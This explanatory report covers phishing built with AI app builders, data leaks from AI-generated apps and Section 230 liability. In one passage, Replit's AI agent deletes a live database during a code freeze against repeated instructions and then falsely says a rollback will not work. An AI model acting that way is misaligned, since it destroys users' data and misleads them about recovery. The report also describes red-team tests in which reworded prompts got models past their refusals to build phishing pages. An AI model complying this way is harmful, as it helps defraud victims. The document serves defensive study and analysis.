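Phishing means posing as a trusted organisation to get people's passwords, card numbers or other personal details. It is an awkward problem for app builders because the phisher may be a paying customer. Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) argued that companies in this market had put growth ahead of preventing abuse. That fairly describes Lovable in early 2025, but it has since added several defences.

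### Why phishers use app builders

A phisher needs a convincing page, a server to run it on and an address that people trust. An app builder supplies all three within minutes, often for free. Lovable gives new sites an address ending in lovable.app. Vercel, an American hosting company whose v0 tool builds sites from prompts, uses vercel.app. According to Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2026* (2026), businesses tend to trust every address under a well-known domain, and phishers also benefit from the host's valid security certificate. The certificate shows only that the connection is encrypted, not that the site is legitimate. Cloudflare's *Vercel-hosted RMM abuse campaign evolves with Telegram C2 for victim filtering* (2026) describes attackers who used Vercel's reputation to get past email filters.

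The most detailed early evidence comes from *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, which the email security company Proofpoint published in August 2025. Proofpoint had detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable web addresses in email each month since February. One February campaign sent hundreds of thousands of messages and affected more than 5,000 organisations. A smaller one in June sent nearly 3,500 messages that led to a fake UPS site, which collected card details and passed them to a Telegram channel. Proofpoint's researchers made working phishing sites with one or two prompts, which Lovable did not refuse.

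Estimates of the scale vary with what researchers count. Trend Micro looked for fake CAPTCHA pages, which imitate the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and found 52 on Vercel, 43 on Lovable and three on Netlify, another host. Norton's *VibeScams* reported that its parent company's products blocked about 140,000 AI-generated scam sites between January and August 2025, and that 12 of the 40 AI web builders it examined hosted many malicious sites. None of these figures measures the share of sites made with app builders that are fraudulent.

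App builders probably still account for a small part of all phishing. *Phishing Activity* (Cybercrime Information Center, 2026) counted 102,947 attacks between May and July 2026 that used an address under a hosting provider's domain, compared with 914,576 domain names that criminals had registered themselves. The first figure includes many providers with no AI tools. Attacks under providers' domains had fallen from 163,341 between November and January, but the trend differs between companies. *Steal Smarter, Not Harder* (DeHarty, 2026) reported that the security company Cofense had seen a significant increase in the abuse of Vercel.

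### A shop's login page and a copy of a bank's

Suppose a hairdresser asks an app builder for a page where customers can log in to see their bookings. The page needs a logo, boxes for an email address and a password, and code to process what people type. A fake bank page needs the same parts. The main difference is that the hairdresser has the right to use the name at the top, and the code does not show who has that right.

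A filter can avoid some of this difficulty by looking for impersonation instead of guessing the creator's intent. *GuardPhish* (2026), a project to protect open-source models from phishing abuse, instructs its classifier to allow ordinary login forms, reject imitations of real brands, and treat uncertain requests as phishing. Lovable's *Platform Rules* (2026) take a similar approach to finished sites, banning one-to-one copies of well-known sites that use the real names and logos. Lovable treats such copies as malicious whatever the creator intended. This is easier to enforce than a rule about intent, but it also catches students who copy a famous site for practice.

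A rule against copying does not help with scam pages that imitate nobody. A page can warn that "your account" has a problem and leave the company's name to the email that linked to it, which the app builder never sees.

### Who can intervene, and what they can see

| Control | Who runs it | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Model developer | The request and the code, but usually not the published site |
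| Prompt filter | App builder | All the prompts in a project and the account that sent them |
| Scan of the finished site | App builder or its contractor | The page, its code and its address |
| Limits on new accounts | App builder | Sign-up details, payments and the number of sites published |
| Reports | Visitors, impersonated companies, security researchers | The page as a victim sees it, and often the message that led there |
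| Takedown | The company that hosts the site | The site and its owner's other projects |
| Blocking | Browser companies and domain registrars | Browsers see the full address; registrars see only the registered domain |

### Refusal by the model

*VibeScamming* (April 2025), by the Israeli security company Guardio Labs, compared how much ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable would help a beginner with a scam. The testers took each system through the same decision tree of prompts for a campaign to steal Microsoft passwords by text message. They gave points for each useful result, so a higher score meant the system had helped the scammer more.

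ChatGPT and Claude both refused the opening request but complied after further prompting, and each scored 25 out of 50 on that stage. Lovable scored 50 because it built a convincing page and put it online immediately. On hosting, ChatGPT scored 4 out of 20, Claude 11 and Lovable 19. Lovable at first declined to store stolen passwords, but the fake page was already live, and it later built a dashboard for viewing the passwords.

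Guardio's test covered a single scenario with one brand, and the scores depended on the testers' judgement. Guardio also sells protection against scams. Still, the test exposed a real weakness in Lovable, and Proofpoint's researchers had a similar experience. Since Lovable has relied heavily on other companies' models, its result suggests that a model developer's safeguards may not be enough once another company builds a product around the model.

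In *PhishGen*, a much larger test from October 2026, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to imitate the login pages of Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo, making 30,192 attempts in total. The models produced something 96.8% of the time, although many of the requests had been reworded to avoid refusals. The researchers then entered made-up passwords to see whether each page would save them. Only 38.7% of the pages that displayed properly did so, compared with 57.8% of 64 real phishing kits, the ready-made packages that criminals buy or share.

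The most dangerous models were capable commercial ones such as GPT 4.1, whose pages worked 89.7% of the time. "Uncensored" models, which people modified to remove refusals, complied with almost every request but often wrote broken code. However, the study tested only small uncensored models, so it doesn't show how a large one would perform.

GPT 5 did much less harm than GPT 4.1. It produced a working page in 27% of attempts (565 of 2,072), counting refusals and broken pages as failures, compared with 85% for GPT 4.1 (1,771 of 2,072). GPT 5 also rarely put the brand's name on the page and tended to produce a generic login form instead. That may be better than a refusal, because an honest creator can still use the form but it makes a poor imitation for a phisher. The researchers did not establish whether OpenAI had trained the model to do this.

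The study's 61 participants rated the imitations' similarity to the real pages at only 2.02 out of 5 on average. But the models used are old by now, and newer ones can probably make better copies.

Model developers can also ban customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described taking down many scam operations that used its models. Banning a phisher who works through an app builder is harder, because the model developer may see only the app builder's account.

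### Prompt filters and site scans

The company that runs an app builder can see more of a project than the model developer can. It can read every prompt, including a series of requests that each look harmless, and compare them with the finished site. Lovable told Proofpoint that in July 2025 it had introduced a daily scan of published projects and a filter that checks prompts as people type them.

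The following month, Lovable's head of security wrote in *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* (Andriushchenko, 2025) that the automated system blocked about 1,000 projects a day and that staff had taken down more than 300 sites in two weeks. Like Roblox's flag counts, these figures do not show how many bad projects the system missed or how many good ones it blocked. Even so, Lovable deserves some credit for publishing them. Vercel and Replit do not appear to have released comparable figures, although Gen, Norton's parent company, found sites on Replit addresses that impersonated the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

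Later in 2025, Lovable hired Guardio, which had given it such a poor score. Guardio now scans every site published on Lovable, which should let Lovable remove malicious ones before anyone visits. Guardio says this prevents "millions of harmful site visits" but has not said how many sites it misses or wrongly flags. Guardio's earlier test gave it relevant experience, but it now has a commercial reason to say that Lovable is safe, so another company should repeat the test.

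Phishing is hard to detect by scanning the finished page. Ji and colleagues ran their pages through Phishpedia, a research tool that recognises companies' logos, and it flagged only 15.5% of them. The models had reproduced the brand's name on 84.4% of the pages but a recognisable logo on only 18.2%. Phishpedia did better on the more dangerous pages, catching 87.5% of GPT 4.1's imitations of Facebook. A scanner that also looked for a famous name next to a password box would presumably catch many more.

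Pages that name no company need a different approach. *TraceScope* (2026) tested a system that interacts with a page as a visitor would and examines what the page does. The system caught only 56% of phishing pages without logos, but logo-based tools caught between roughly 0% and 12%.

Phishers can also keep the fake login page on another server. In several of the campaigns Proofpoint described, the Lovable site showed only a maths CAPTCHA and then sent the visitor to a fake Microsoft page hosted elsewhere. A scanner has to follow the link to find the fake page, and the phisher can change that page after the scan. Guardio says it also looks for "bridge pages" like these Lovable sites.

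Some obvious scam sites still get through. *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (Axios, May 2026) reported that the security company Red Access had found Lovable sites impersonating Bank of America, FedEx, Trader Joe's and McDonald's. Lovable then began to review and remove them. Axios did not report how many there were or when they went live. But Lovable had been scanning published projects for months, and copies of such famous brands should be among the easiest to find.

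### Limits on new accounts

Filters and scans matter less if a phisher can open a new account whenever the old one stops working. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found phishing sites made with an app builder that let people publish without verifying an email address or phone number. When Proofpoint investigated Lovable, the free plan allowed five prompts a day, and Proofpoint's researchers needed fewer than five to make a complete phishing site. Lovable said it would add checks that autumn to identify and block fraudulent accounts.

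App builders could learn from Roblox, which asks for more proof of identity when a creator wants to reach children. An app builder could let new accounts publish ordinary pages immediately but require a verified phone number or payment card before a page can collect passwords or card details. Most beginners would never notice this requirement. A phisher could use a stolen card, but would need a new one after each ban.

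Scammers can also copy phishing sites from other users' accounts. Lovable let users adapt any project made on its free plan, including the fake UPS site, whose project name contained the word "harvester". Anyone could have used a prompt to change the site's brand and redirect the stolen data. Lovable removed the project after Proofpoint reported it. An app builder that records which projects are copies of others can check all the copies when it removes the original.

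### Reports and takedown

Visitors and impersonated companies can report sites that the automated systems miss. They may also have the email or text message that led to the site, which is often the clearest evidence of fraud. But many visitors won't know whom to contact. Free Lovable sites carry a Lovable badge, while paying customers can remove it and use their own domain.

In 2025, Okta, a company that manages employee logins, discovered that phishers were using Vercel's app builder v0 to copy sign-in pages, including Okta's own. Vercel blocked the sites Okta had identified and worked with Okta on a better way for outsiders to report abuse, according to Axios' *Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds* (2025).

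Lovable promises on its help page *Phishing/Fraud Report* to act within 24 hours on confirmed violations and to prioritize active phishing. A day would be too slow for many campaigns. Suppose half of the people who will ever click on a phishing link do so in the first four hours, half of the rest in the next four, and so on. A takedown after 24 hours would prevent only about 2% of the clicks, compared with 84% for a takedown after one hour.

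A takedown also achieves little if the phisher publishes the site again, which DeHarty found was easy on Vercel. Removing everything connected to the same operation is more effective. Lovable did this in 2025, when it removed a group of hundreds of phishing domains within a week of Proofpoint's report.

### Browsers and registrars

If the host is slow to take down a phishing site, browsers can warn people before they open it. Browsers usually rely on lists of known malicious addresses, which work poorly against a site that is an hour old. Browsers can block a single Lovable address without affecting the others. Blocking all of lovable.app would protect more people from phishing, but it would also block every legitimate site there, such as a hairdresser's booking page.

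Domain registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, can suspend lovable.app as a whole but not a single site under it. They may not notice the problem, because Interisle counts a hosting provider's domain only once in its abuse totals for registrars, however many phishing sites use it. A registrar can act against a single site if the phisher has bought a separate domain for it.

The impersonated company can also make stolen passwords less useful. *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (De la Hoz, 2025) recommends sign-in methods that work only at the genuine web address, so an employee fooled by a perfect copy still cannot log in to it. Okta sells such a product, but the reasoning is sound. These sign-in methods don't protect card numbers or home addresses, which people can type into any form.

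### Legitimate work that filters block

Strict filters also stop honest people. A designer who works for a bank may ask for the same page as a phisher, and a company that trains its staff to recognise phishing needs realistic examples. Lovable's *Project Blocked/Taken Down* acknowledges that the company's systems sometimes flag legitimate projects as phishing, and says it restores them on appeal. It does not say how often these mistakes happen or how long an appeal takes.

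Complaints from customers of Firebase, Google's hosting service, show how enforcement against phishing can go wrong. In *Stuck appeal ticket*, rblackler (2026) wrote that Google had suspended a digital magazine's application form, which asked for names, email addresses and Instagram accounts. In *URGENT*, Tolstoy (2026) wrote that an appeal required proof of ownership, which Google's software could not check because the site was suspended. In the forum thread *Antigravity access disabled account-wide (403 permission_denied)*, a developer said they had lost access to Google's AI coding tool after Google flagged a page that reportedly only let people sign in with Google or Microsoft. These accounts are one-sided, and Google may have had reasons that the customers left out.

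App builders have reason to be stricter with prompts than with established sites, because a mistaken refusal usually delays a creator by a few minutes, while a mistaken takedown can close a business. When a scan raises doubts about a site that has run for months, the app builder could disable only the form that collects personal details until someone has reviewed it. This would protect visitors almost as well as a takedown, and a hairdresser's customers, for example, could still look up the opening hours.

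### Where blocked phishers go

Some phishers will move to tools that nobody supervises, most obviously open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ji and colleagues found that 79.1% of the pages made with Llama 4 worked. They classed it as a commercial model, but Meta has released its weights, so a phisher could run it without any app builder's filter. De la Hoz also found public copies of the v0 application on the code-sharing site GitHub.

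Criminals also sell their own AI products. Maundrill's *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* (2026) reported on Athena StealthRoute, a phishing service with a built-in "AI Studio". Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) described a similar kit called BlueKit. Many phishers don't need AI, though. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) examined 1,300 phishing kits and found that most used simple, well-known techniques.

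Displacement weakens the case for very strict prompt filters, since they inconvenience honest creators while a phisher can get the code elsewhere. It weakens the case for scans and takedowns much less, because a phisher who writes a page with a downloaded model still has to put it online. Without an app builder's trusted address, the phisher may have to buy a domain, which a registrar can suspend, or find a less careful host. Davison (2026), in *Corporate phishing technique uses popular AI web development platform*, reported in June that the security company Kaspersky, which had earlier described similar attacks through Google's services and the app builder Bubble, had found attackers misusing Tencent's EdgeOne Pages. Hosts could make it harder for phishers to move between them by sharing what they know about the ones they remove.

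## Security faults in apps whose makers cannot read the code

An honest creator can expose as many people's personal details as a phisher can steal, because an app can work as intended and still have a security fault that its creator doesn't know to look for. Such faults existed before AI, but AI app builders let people publish databases full of personal information without knowing that their apps contain a database.

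### How a working booking app can leak its data

Suppose the hairdresser asks Lovable for an app where customers can log in, book a haircut and see their appointments. To store this information, Lovable most often connects the app to a database hosted by Supabase. Supabase says that people who build with Lovable never ask for a database. They describe an idea, and Lovable decides what the app needs and creates the tables.

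The app stores all bookings in one table, where each row holds a customer's name, phone number and appointment time. When a customer called Anna opens the app, the code in her browser requests her rows directly from the database. The request includes a key that identifies the app. This key is public by design, because every visitor's browser needs a copy, so it cannot keep strangers out.

The protection has to come from a rule in the database itself, set through a feature called row-level security. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* gives the example `user_id = auth.uid()`. This rule compares the owner recorded in each row with the account that sent the request, and the database returns only the rows where the two match.

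Without the rule, the app still looks right, because Anna's browser requests only Anna's rows. But anyone can copy that request, delete the part that limits it to Anna, and receive the details of every customer. If the database also accepts changes from strangers, they can cancel appointments or mark an unpaid bill as paid.

The hairdresser would probably test the app by logging in, making a booking and checking that it appears. That test passes with or without the rule. Benchmarks of AI-written code have the same problem, because an app can pass every test of whether it works and still be insecure. Measuring security requires a second set of tests that attack the app.

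### Missing access rules in Lovable apps

In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) described finding this fault in March 2025 on Linkable, a site made with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. Changing one request returned the site's whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses. Palmer and a colleague then used a script to test 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase and found inadequate access rules in 170 (10.3%). Some exposed payment details, and others exposed secret keys for paid services, which a thief could use at the creator's expense.

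The script scanned only homepages and never logged in, so it probably missed some faults. Palmer also worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, so the findings call for some caution. But an engineer at the software company Palantir independently found the same problem in April and extracted people's home addresses and personal debts.

By Palmer's account, Lovable first denied the problem on social media, then confirmed receiving an email about it but did not otherwise reply. In late April it added a security scan. A month later, Palmer tested Linkable again and found that its rules now worked for people who were logged in, but that removing the login details from a request bypassed the rules completely. Palmer was able to add a record marked "paid" without paying.

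The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE reproduces the entry for this fault in CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) rates the fault's severity 9.3 out of 10 and records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Whoever should pay for a leak, Lovable and Supabase were better able to prevent it than the customer. The hairdresser did not choose the database or write its rules. Lovable could have created the right rule along with each table, and Supabase could have refused to share any table without one.

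### How common exposed apps were in 2026

Security companies found the same kind of fault on a much larger scale in 2026. *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reported on a survey by UpGuard, which attributed much of the exposure to apps written by AI agents. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) covered a study in which the Hamburg company Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt examined Lovable projects. KIberblick's *Grok Build* (2026) covered a study in which the company Claroc examined apps made with Grok, the AI system from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). Axios had reported in May on a broader search by Red Access.

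| Survey | What researchers examined | Open without a login | With personal or sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Access, May | Projects made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify | 380,000 | About 5,000 |
| UpGuard, September | About 300,000 sites that use Supabase | 16,326 | 9,104 |
| Crissy Field, November | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | 24,664 | 7,403 with email addresses |
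| Claroc, November | 37,571 Grok apps | 35,578 | About one in ten |

The third column overstates the problem, because many of these apps were supposed to be open. Most of the Grok apps were harmless games, calculators and landing pages. Crissy Field would have counted a hairdresser's site among the 24,664 even though its price list should be available to everyone.

The last column is more worrying, but it also needs careful interpretation. Some of the email addresses Crissy Field found were public contact addresses or test data. Its sample came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and does not represent all Lovable apps. The company also sells security reviews. Still, some of its examples are clearly serious. One forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages, and Crissy Field also found over 1,000 records with passport numbers.

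Some of the counts may be too low. Crissy Field did not download whole databases. According to Abbi Labs, a company that sells security monitoring, UpGuard asked each site for a table called "users", so it could have missed a booking app that kept the same information under "customers".

It is hard to tell from these surveys whether Lovable apps have become safer since Palmer's test. The 7,403 projects with exposed email addresses are 21% of the Lovable projects that used Supabase, but less than 5% of the 159,041 Lovable projects in the archive. Palmer's 10.3% covered only showcased projects and counted other kinds of data too. The surveys do show that thousands of apps were still exposed more than a year after Lovable learned of the problem. Lovable told Handelsblatt that the problem affects the whole industry, which is true but does not explain why so many of its own projects still had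 it.

*AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder wrote none of its code. Anyone could read and change everything in its Supabase database, including 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. With those tokens, a stranger could have posted as any agent on the site. In another case, a researcher claimed that an exam app built with Lovable had exposed more than 18,000 users. An attacker could have altered grades and deleted accounts, according to *Supabase and Lovable*, a brief incident summary by Rankiteo.

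### Apps that were public by default

The Grok apps were exposed through their sharing settings, a simpler cause than a missing database rule. Grok keeps an app private until its creator shares it, then offers three choices: "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you". In Claroc's paid account, "Anyone with the link" was already selected, and someone who only wanted to show an app to a colleague could easily leave that setting unchanged.

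Even the company's own staff made this mistake. Claroc found 24 apps with internal information from staff of SpaceXSI and its social network X, including a confidential advertising proposal to a US federal agency. Other apps contained an intensive-care patient's laboratory results and a hospital group's list of more than 3,500 employees. These creators probably knew that the information was sensitive but may not have realised that publishing the apps would let strangers see it.

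Red Access found a similar pattern in May. Some of the tools it examined made apps public unless the creator changed a setting, and search engines had indexed many of them, so strangers could find them without a link. According to Index.vn, which summarised reporting by Wired, three of the four companies complained that Red Access had not given them enough information or time to respond, but they did not deny that the apps were public.

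### Faults in the platform itself

A creator can get every setting right and still lose data if the platform has a fault. Base44 is an app builder that the website company Wix bought in 2025. In July of that year, the security company Wiz found a way into private apps that Base44's customers had built, including human resources apps and internal chatbots.

Every Base44 app had an identification code visible in its web address. An attacker could get a working account by copying the code, sending it with an email address to Base44's registration system, and confirming the address with a one-time password. This worked even when the app's owner had turned off sign-ups and required employees to use their company login, because the registration system did not check the app's privacy setting.

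Only Base44 could have prevented this, since its customers had already chosen the strictest setting available. Wiz reported the flaw on July 9 and confirmed the next day that outsiders could no longer register. Base44 made the repair on its own servers, so it protected every app at once and customers did not have to do anything. Wix reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

Creators cannot fix a flaw in a platform's own systems, so their apps stay exposed until the platform repairs it. In July 2026, CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, warned of one in Adalo, a service for building apps without code (*Adalo Database API Enables Cross-App User Data Extraction*, 2026). Any logged-in user could retrieve full user records from any Adalo app, however its creator had configured it. The flaw affected more than a million apps, and CERT/CC said developers could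 neither prevent nor fix the exposure. SQ Magazine reported that a researcher disclosed a flaw in Lovable's own systems in March 2026, but that older projects stayed exposed for weeks.

### An agent with access to live data

In Replit's best-known accident, in July 2025, its AI agent deleted an app's live database during a "code freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was spending 12 days building the app with the agent. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reported that the database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, and that Lemkin had told the agent 11 times to leave the live system alone.

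The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. A beginner might well have believed the agent and given up.

Lemkin could have avoided the loss by not giving an experimental agent anything valuable to work on, but Replit was in a better position to prevent it. The agent had permission to delete live data, and an instruction in a prompt did not remove that permission. Even if an agent ignored such an instruction in only one session in 100,000, a platform with a million sessions a day would have ten violations a day.

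Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". NDTV reported that Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised to review what had gone wrong. Replit also announced automatic separation of test data from live data and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any.

Replit now builds that separation into its product. Its documentation describes one database for development, which the agent uses, and another for the published app. If the hairdresser asks for a new calendar and the agent empties the table while building it, the real bookings should survive. The separation offers less protection when the hairdresser publishes a new version that changes how the live table is organised, so backups still matter. Neither measure prevents leaks, because a thief could still copy the live table.

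### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it handles best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Secure defaults | Rules and privacy settings that nobody thought about | Existing apps, and settings that someone later loosens |
| Automatic scan before publication | Known mistakes with a recognisable pattern | Rules that exist but allow too much |
| Separate test and live databases | Accidental damage by an agent | Leaks |
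| Warning to the creator | Problems the creator understands | Most technical faults |
| Repair across all hosted apps | Flaws in the platform's shared code | Mistakes particular to one app |

Secure defaults seem the most valuable of these for beginners, because they make a forgotten rule easy to notice. If the hairdresser forgets a rule under a closed default, the booking page stays empty and the hairdresser notices immediately. With an open default, the app would work but leak data.

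Since October 30, 2026, Supabase no longer makes new tables available by default through the interface that browsers use, according to Abbi Labs. Existing tables keep the access they had. The change could achieve less than it should if an app's maker complains that a page is empty and the AI fixes it by opening the table to everyone. App-building platforms should create a suitable access rule along with each table and require a separate confirmation before the AI can loosen it.

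### What a scan can miss

Lovable's first scanner checked whether a table had any access rule but not whether the rule was right, according to Palmer. For the booking table, the difference looks like this:

| Rule on the booking table | Who can read all the bookings | Result of a scan for any rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone | Fails |
| Allow everyone | Anyone | Passes |
| Allow anyone with an account | Anyone who signs up | Passes |
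| Allow customers to read their own rows | No customer or stranger | Passes |

Two of the three dangerous versions pass the scan. Some creators may be worse off than with no scan, because they would otherwise have asked someone to check the app and now think they don't need to.

A better scan would try to break into the app, without requiring the hairdresser to understand the code. The app builder could create two fake customer accounts in a test copy of the app, log in as one customer, and try to read and change the other's booking. It should then repeat the attempt without logging in, which would have caught the fault Palmer found when retesting Linkable.

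The scanner needs information about who is supposed to see what. The price list should be public, and the hairdresser needs to see every booking. The app builder could ask ordinary questions, such as whether customers should be able to see each other's phone numbers, and use the answers to write both the rules and the tests.

Lovable now runs a quick scan automatically whenever someone publishes, but creators have to start the more thorough scan themselves. According to KIberblick, Lovable does not promise complete security from either scan. The people who most need the thorough scan are probably the least likely to know it exists, so it would make sense for Lovable to run it automatically on any app that stores personal data.

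Thorough scans take more work partly because their findings need checking. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) used several AI agents to audit the code of real apps, then removed duplicate findings and validated the rest. An app-building platform that skipped validation would pass false alarms on to creators who have no way to recognise them.

### Why warnings are weak

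Suppose the scan finds the fault and displays "Row-level security is disabled on table bookings". A programmer would know this is urgent, but the hairdresser sees an unfamiliar phrase about an app that appears to work. The hairdresser can ignore it, ask the AI to fix it, or pay someone to look. Asking the AI is the obvious choice and may well work. But the hairdresser can't tell a real repair from a rule that only removes the warning, and if the scan checks only that a rule exists, the warning will disappear in both cases.

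A warning is more useful if it describes the consequence. A hairdresser who has made an app needs no technical knowledge to understand "Anyone on the internet can read your customers' phone numbers", shown with a button that displays what a stranger would see. Even then, the platform should not publish the table of customer data until someone has fixed the problem, because the customers whose numbers are at risk never see the warning.

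Existing apps are harder to protect, since Supabase's new default does not cover them and suddenly closing every open table would break sites that rely on public data. Lovable could start with open tables that contain phone numbers, passport numbers or passwords. It could notify the owners, offer a tested repair, and after a short deadline block public access to those tables unless the owners confirm in plain language that the data should be public. Some apps would stop working for a while, but that seems acceptable to keep their users' sensitive data private.

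## What courts have held about platform liability

If strangers copy the phone numbers from the hairdresser's booking app, a customer might sue the hairdresser, Lovable or both. In the United States, Lovable's lawyers would probably invoke Section 230 first, a 1996 statute that shields online services from most liability for content that other people provide. Courts have worked out many of its limits, almost always in cases where people wrote the disputed content themselves. It is therefore fairly clear how the statute applies to a lie that someone types into a game, but much less clear how it applies to a game that the platform's own AI wrote.

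### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 partly because of a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. The judge treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post because the company moderated its message boards. A service that moderated nothing might have escaped liability, so the ruling gave companies a reason to stop moderating.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, rejects a claim if the defendant is an online service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and somebody else provided that information. If the creator of the forest game typed a lie about a neighbour onto a wooden sign, the neighbour could sue the creator, but a suit against Roblox would almost certainly fail, even if Roblox had received a complaint and left the sign up.

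The statute has exceptions, including for federal crimes, intellectual property and some sex trafficking claims. Most plaintiffs cannot use these, so they argue either that the service helped create the unlawful content or that their claim does not concern publishing.

### When the service helps create the content

The leading case on the first argument concerned Roommates.com, a site that matched people renting out spare rooms with people looking for a room. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to say what they wanted in a roommate. It used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. Two fair-housing groups sued for discrimination.

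In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect a roommate-matching site's required questions about sex, sexual orientation and children, or its filtering of listings by the answers, because the company had designed both. Section 230 did protect the site's open comment box, where some users had asked for roommates of a particular race or religion, because the company had only published what they chose to write. The court's test was whether a service "contributes materially" to what makes the content unlawful. Running a general search tool or correcting spelling does not meet that test.

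Roommates.com still won in 2012, when the same court decided that the housing laws did not apply to choosing a roommate. Even without immunity, a company is liable only if the plaintiff proves that it broke the law.

### When the claim attacks the design

*Lemmon v. Snap* established the second argument in the Ninth Circuit. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed over a photo or video. In 2017, three young men died in a car crash in Wisconsin shortly after one of them used the filter, which recorded 123 miles per hour. The parents of two of them alleged that many users expected the app to reward them for passing 100, and that Snap knew this.

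The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in 2021. The parents had made a design claim, meaning they blamed how Snap built its product rather than the content users put on it. Snap could have removed the filter without reviewing users' photos.

Later rulings show how narrow this argument can be. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a 15-year-old boy pretended to be an adult on a dating app, which matched him with men who raped him. His lawyers called the matching a design defect. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim, because Grindr could have met the supposed duty only by controlling which users communicated.

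Section 230 may not protect a platform that breaks a specific promise to its users. Yolo, an anonymous messaging app, had told users that it would unmask and ban people who sent harassing messages. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit let users sue on the allegation that Yolo never did so, but rejected their claim that anonymity was itself a defect. The court considered Grindr's description of its service as safe and secure too general to enforce. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California federal judge also applied Section 230 to claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while it carried cryptocurrency scams. The plaintiffs may revise their complaint.

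Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendations, which matters to any platform that ranks games. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and nearby states, held in 2024 that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own speech. The Fourth Circuit reached roughly the opposite conclusion about Facebook in 2025.

### When the platform's AI wrote the game

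No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a game or app that the platform's own AI built from a creator's prompt. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as its provider. More than one party can therefore be the provider of the same content, so the creator's involvement doesn't automatically protect the platform. The outcome would probably depend on who supplied the part that caused the harm.

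| What went wrong | Platform's best argument | Plaintiff's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A creator typed a lie, and the game displays it word for word | Someone else provided the content | Little that existing cases support |
| A creator asked for a copy of a bank's login page, and the AI built it | The creator chose the unlawful purpose | The AI produced the resemblance that makes the page unlawful |
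| A creator asked for a forest, and the AI added a false accusation against a real person | The creator accepted the draft and published it | Nobody else wrote the accusation |
| The AI left out an access rule, and an app leaked its customers' details | The customers typed the information that leaked | The claim is about the missing rule |

The second row is the hardest case. A platform could compare its AI to the open comment box on Roommates.com, because the AI would have built an honest page for an honest request. But unlike a comment box, the AI wrote the page, choosing the layout and wording that fooled the victims. The phisher may have been unable to produce them alone.

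The platform's case looks weaker in the third row, because a 10-year-old who asked for a forest did not provide an accusation they never requested and may not have noticed. The platform could still win on other grounds, such as lack of fault under defamation law.

The leaking app resembles *Lemmon* because Lovable could have created the missing rule without reading any customer's details or changing what anyone published. A court would still have to consider whether Lovable owed a duty to the hairdresser's customers, and whether its terms shifted any responsibility to the hairdresser.

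Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that they did not think it covered generative AI. Judges can ignore their view because they interpret the text Congress passed, but that text also favours the plaintiff when the AI supplied the harmful part. A platform faces even more risk when the AI generates content during play, because no human creator has accepted the output before a player sees it.

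### The federal cases against Roblox

The largest group of lawsuits against Roblox concerns adults who used the platform to find children. In December 2025 a panel of federal judges sent these cases to Chief Judge Richard Seeborg in the Northern District of California as MDL 3166. In multidistrict litigation (MDL), one judge handles the evidence and motions before trial, but each family keeps its own claim.

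The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* describes what the families allege. Adults found and groomed children on Roblox, then persuaded them to continue on another service such as Discord, Snapchat or Instagram, often to exchange sexual images. Some of the adults went on to assault the children. The families bring four main claims:

- Misrepresentation: Roblox told parents that the platform was safe when it was not.
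- Negligence: Roblox failed to take reasonable care to protect children.
- Failure to warn: it did not tell families enough about the danger.
- Design defect: it built the platform without adequate protections, such as age verification.

These are allegations, and no court has found Roblox liable for them. The panel expected the company to rely on Section 230 and the First Amendment, and to argue that it had no duty to protect users from other people's crimes. It also expected Roblox to argue that the adults' crimes were a "superseding cause", an intervening act serious enough to relieve the company of responsibility for what followed.

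Judge Seeborg has to follow Ninth Circuit precedent on Section 230, so *Grindr* is a serious obstacle for a claim that Roblox should have kept adults and children from talking. The misrepresentation claims may do better if families can point to specific statements about, for example, what a parental control would block.

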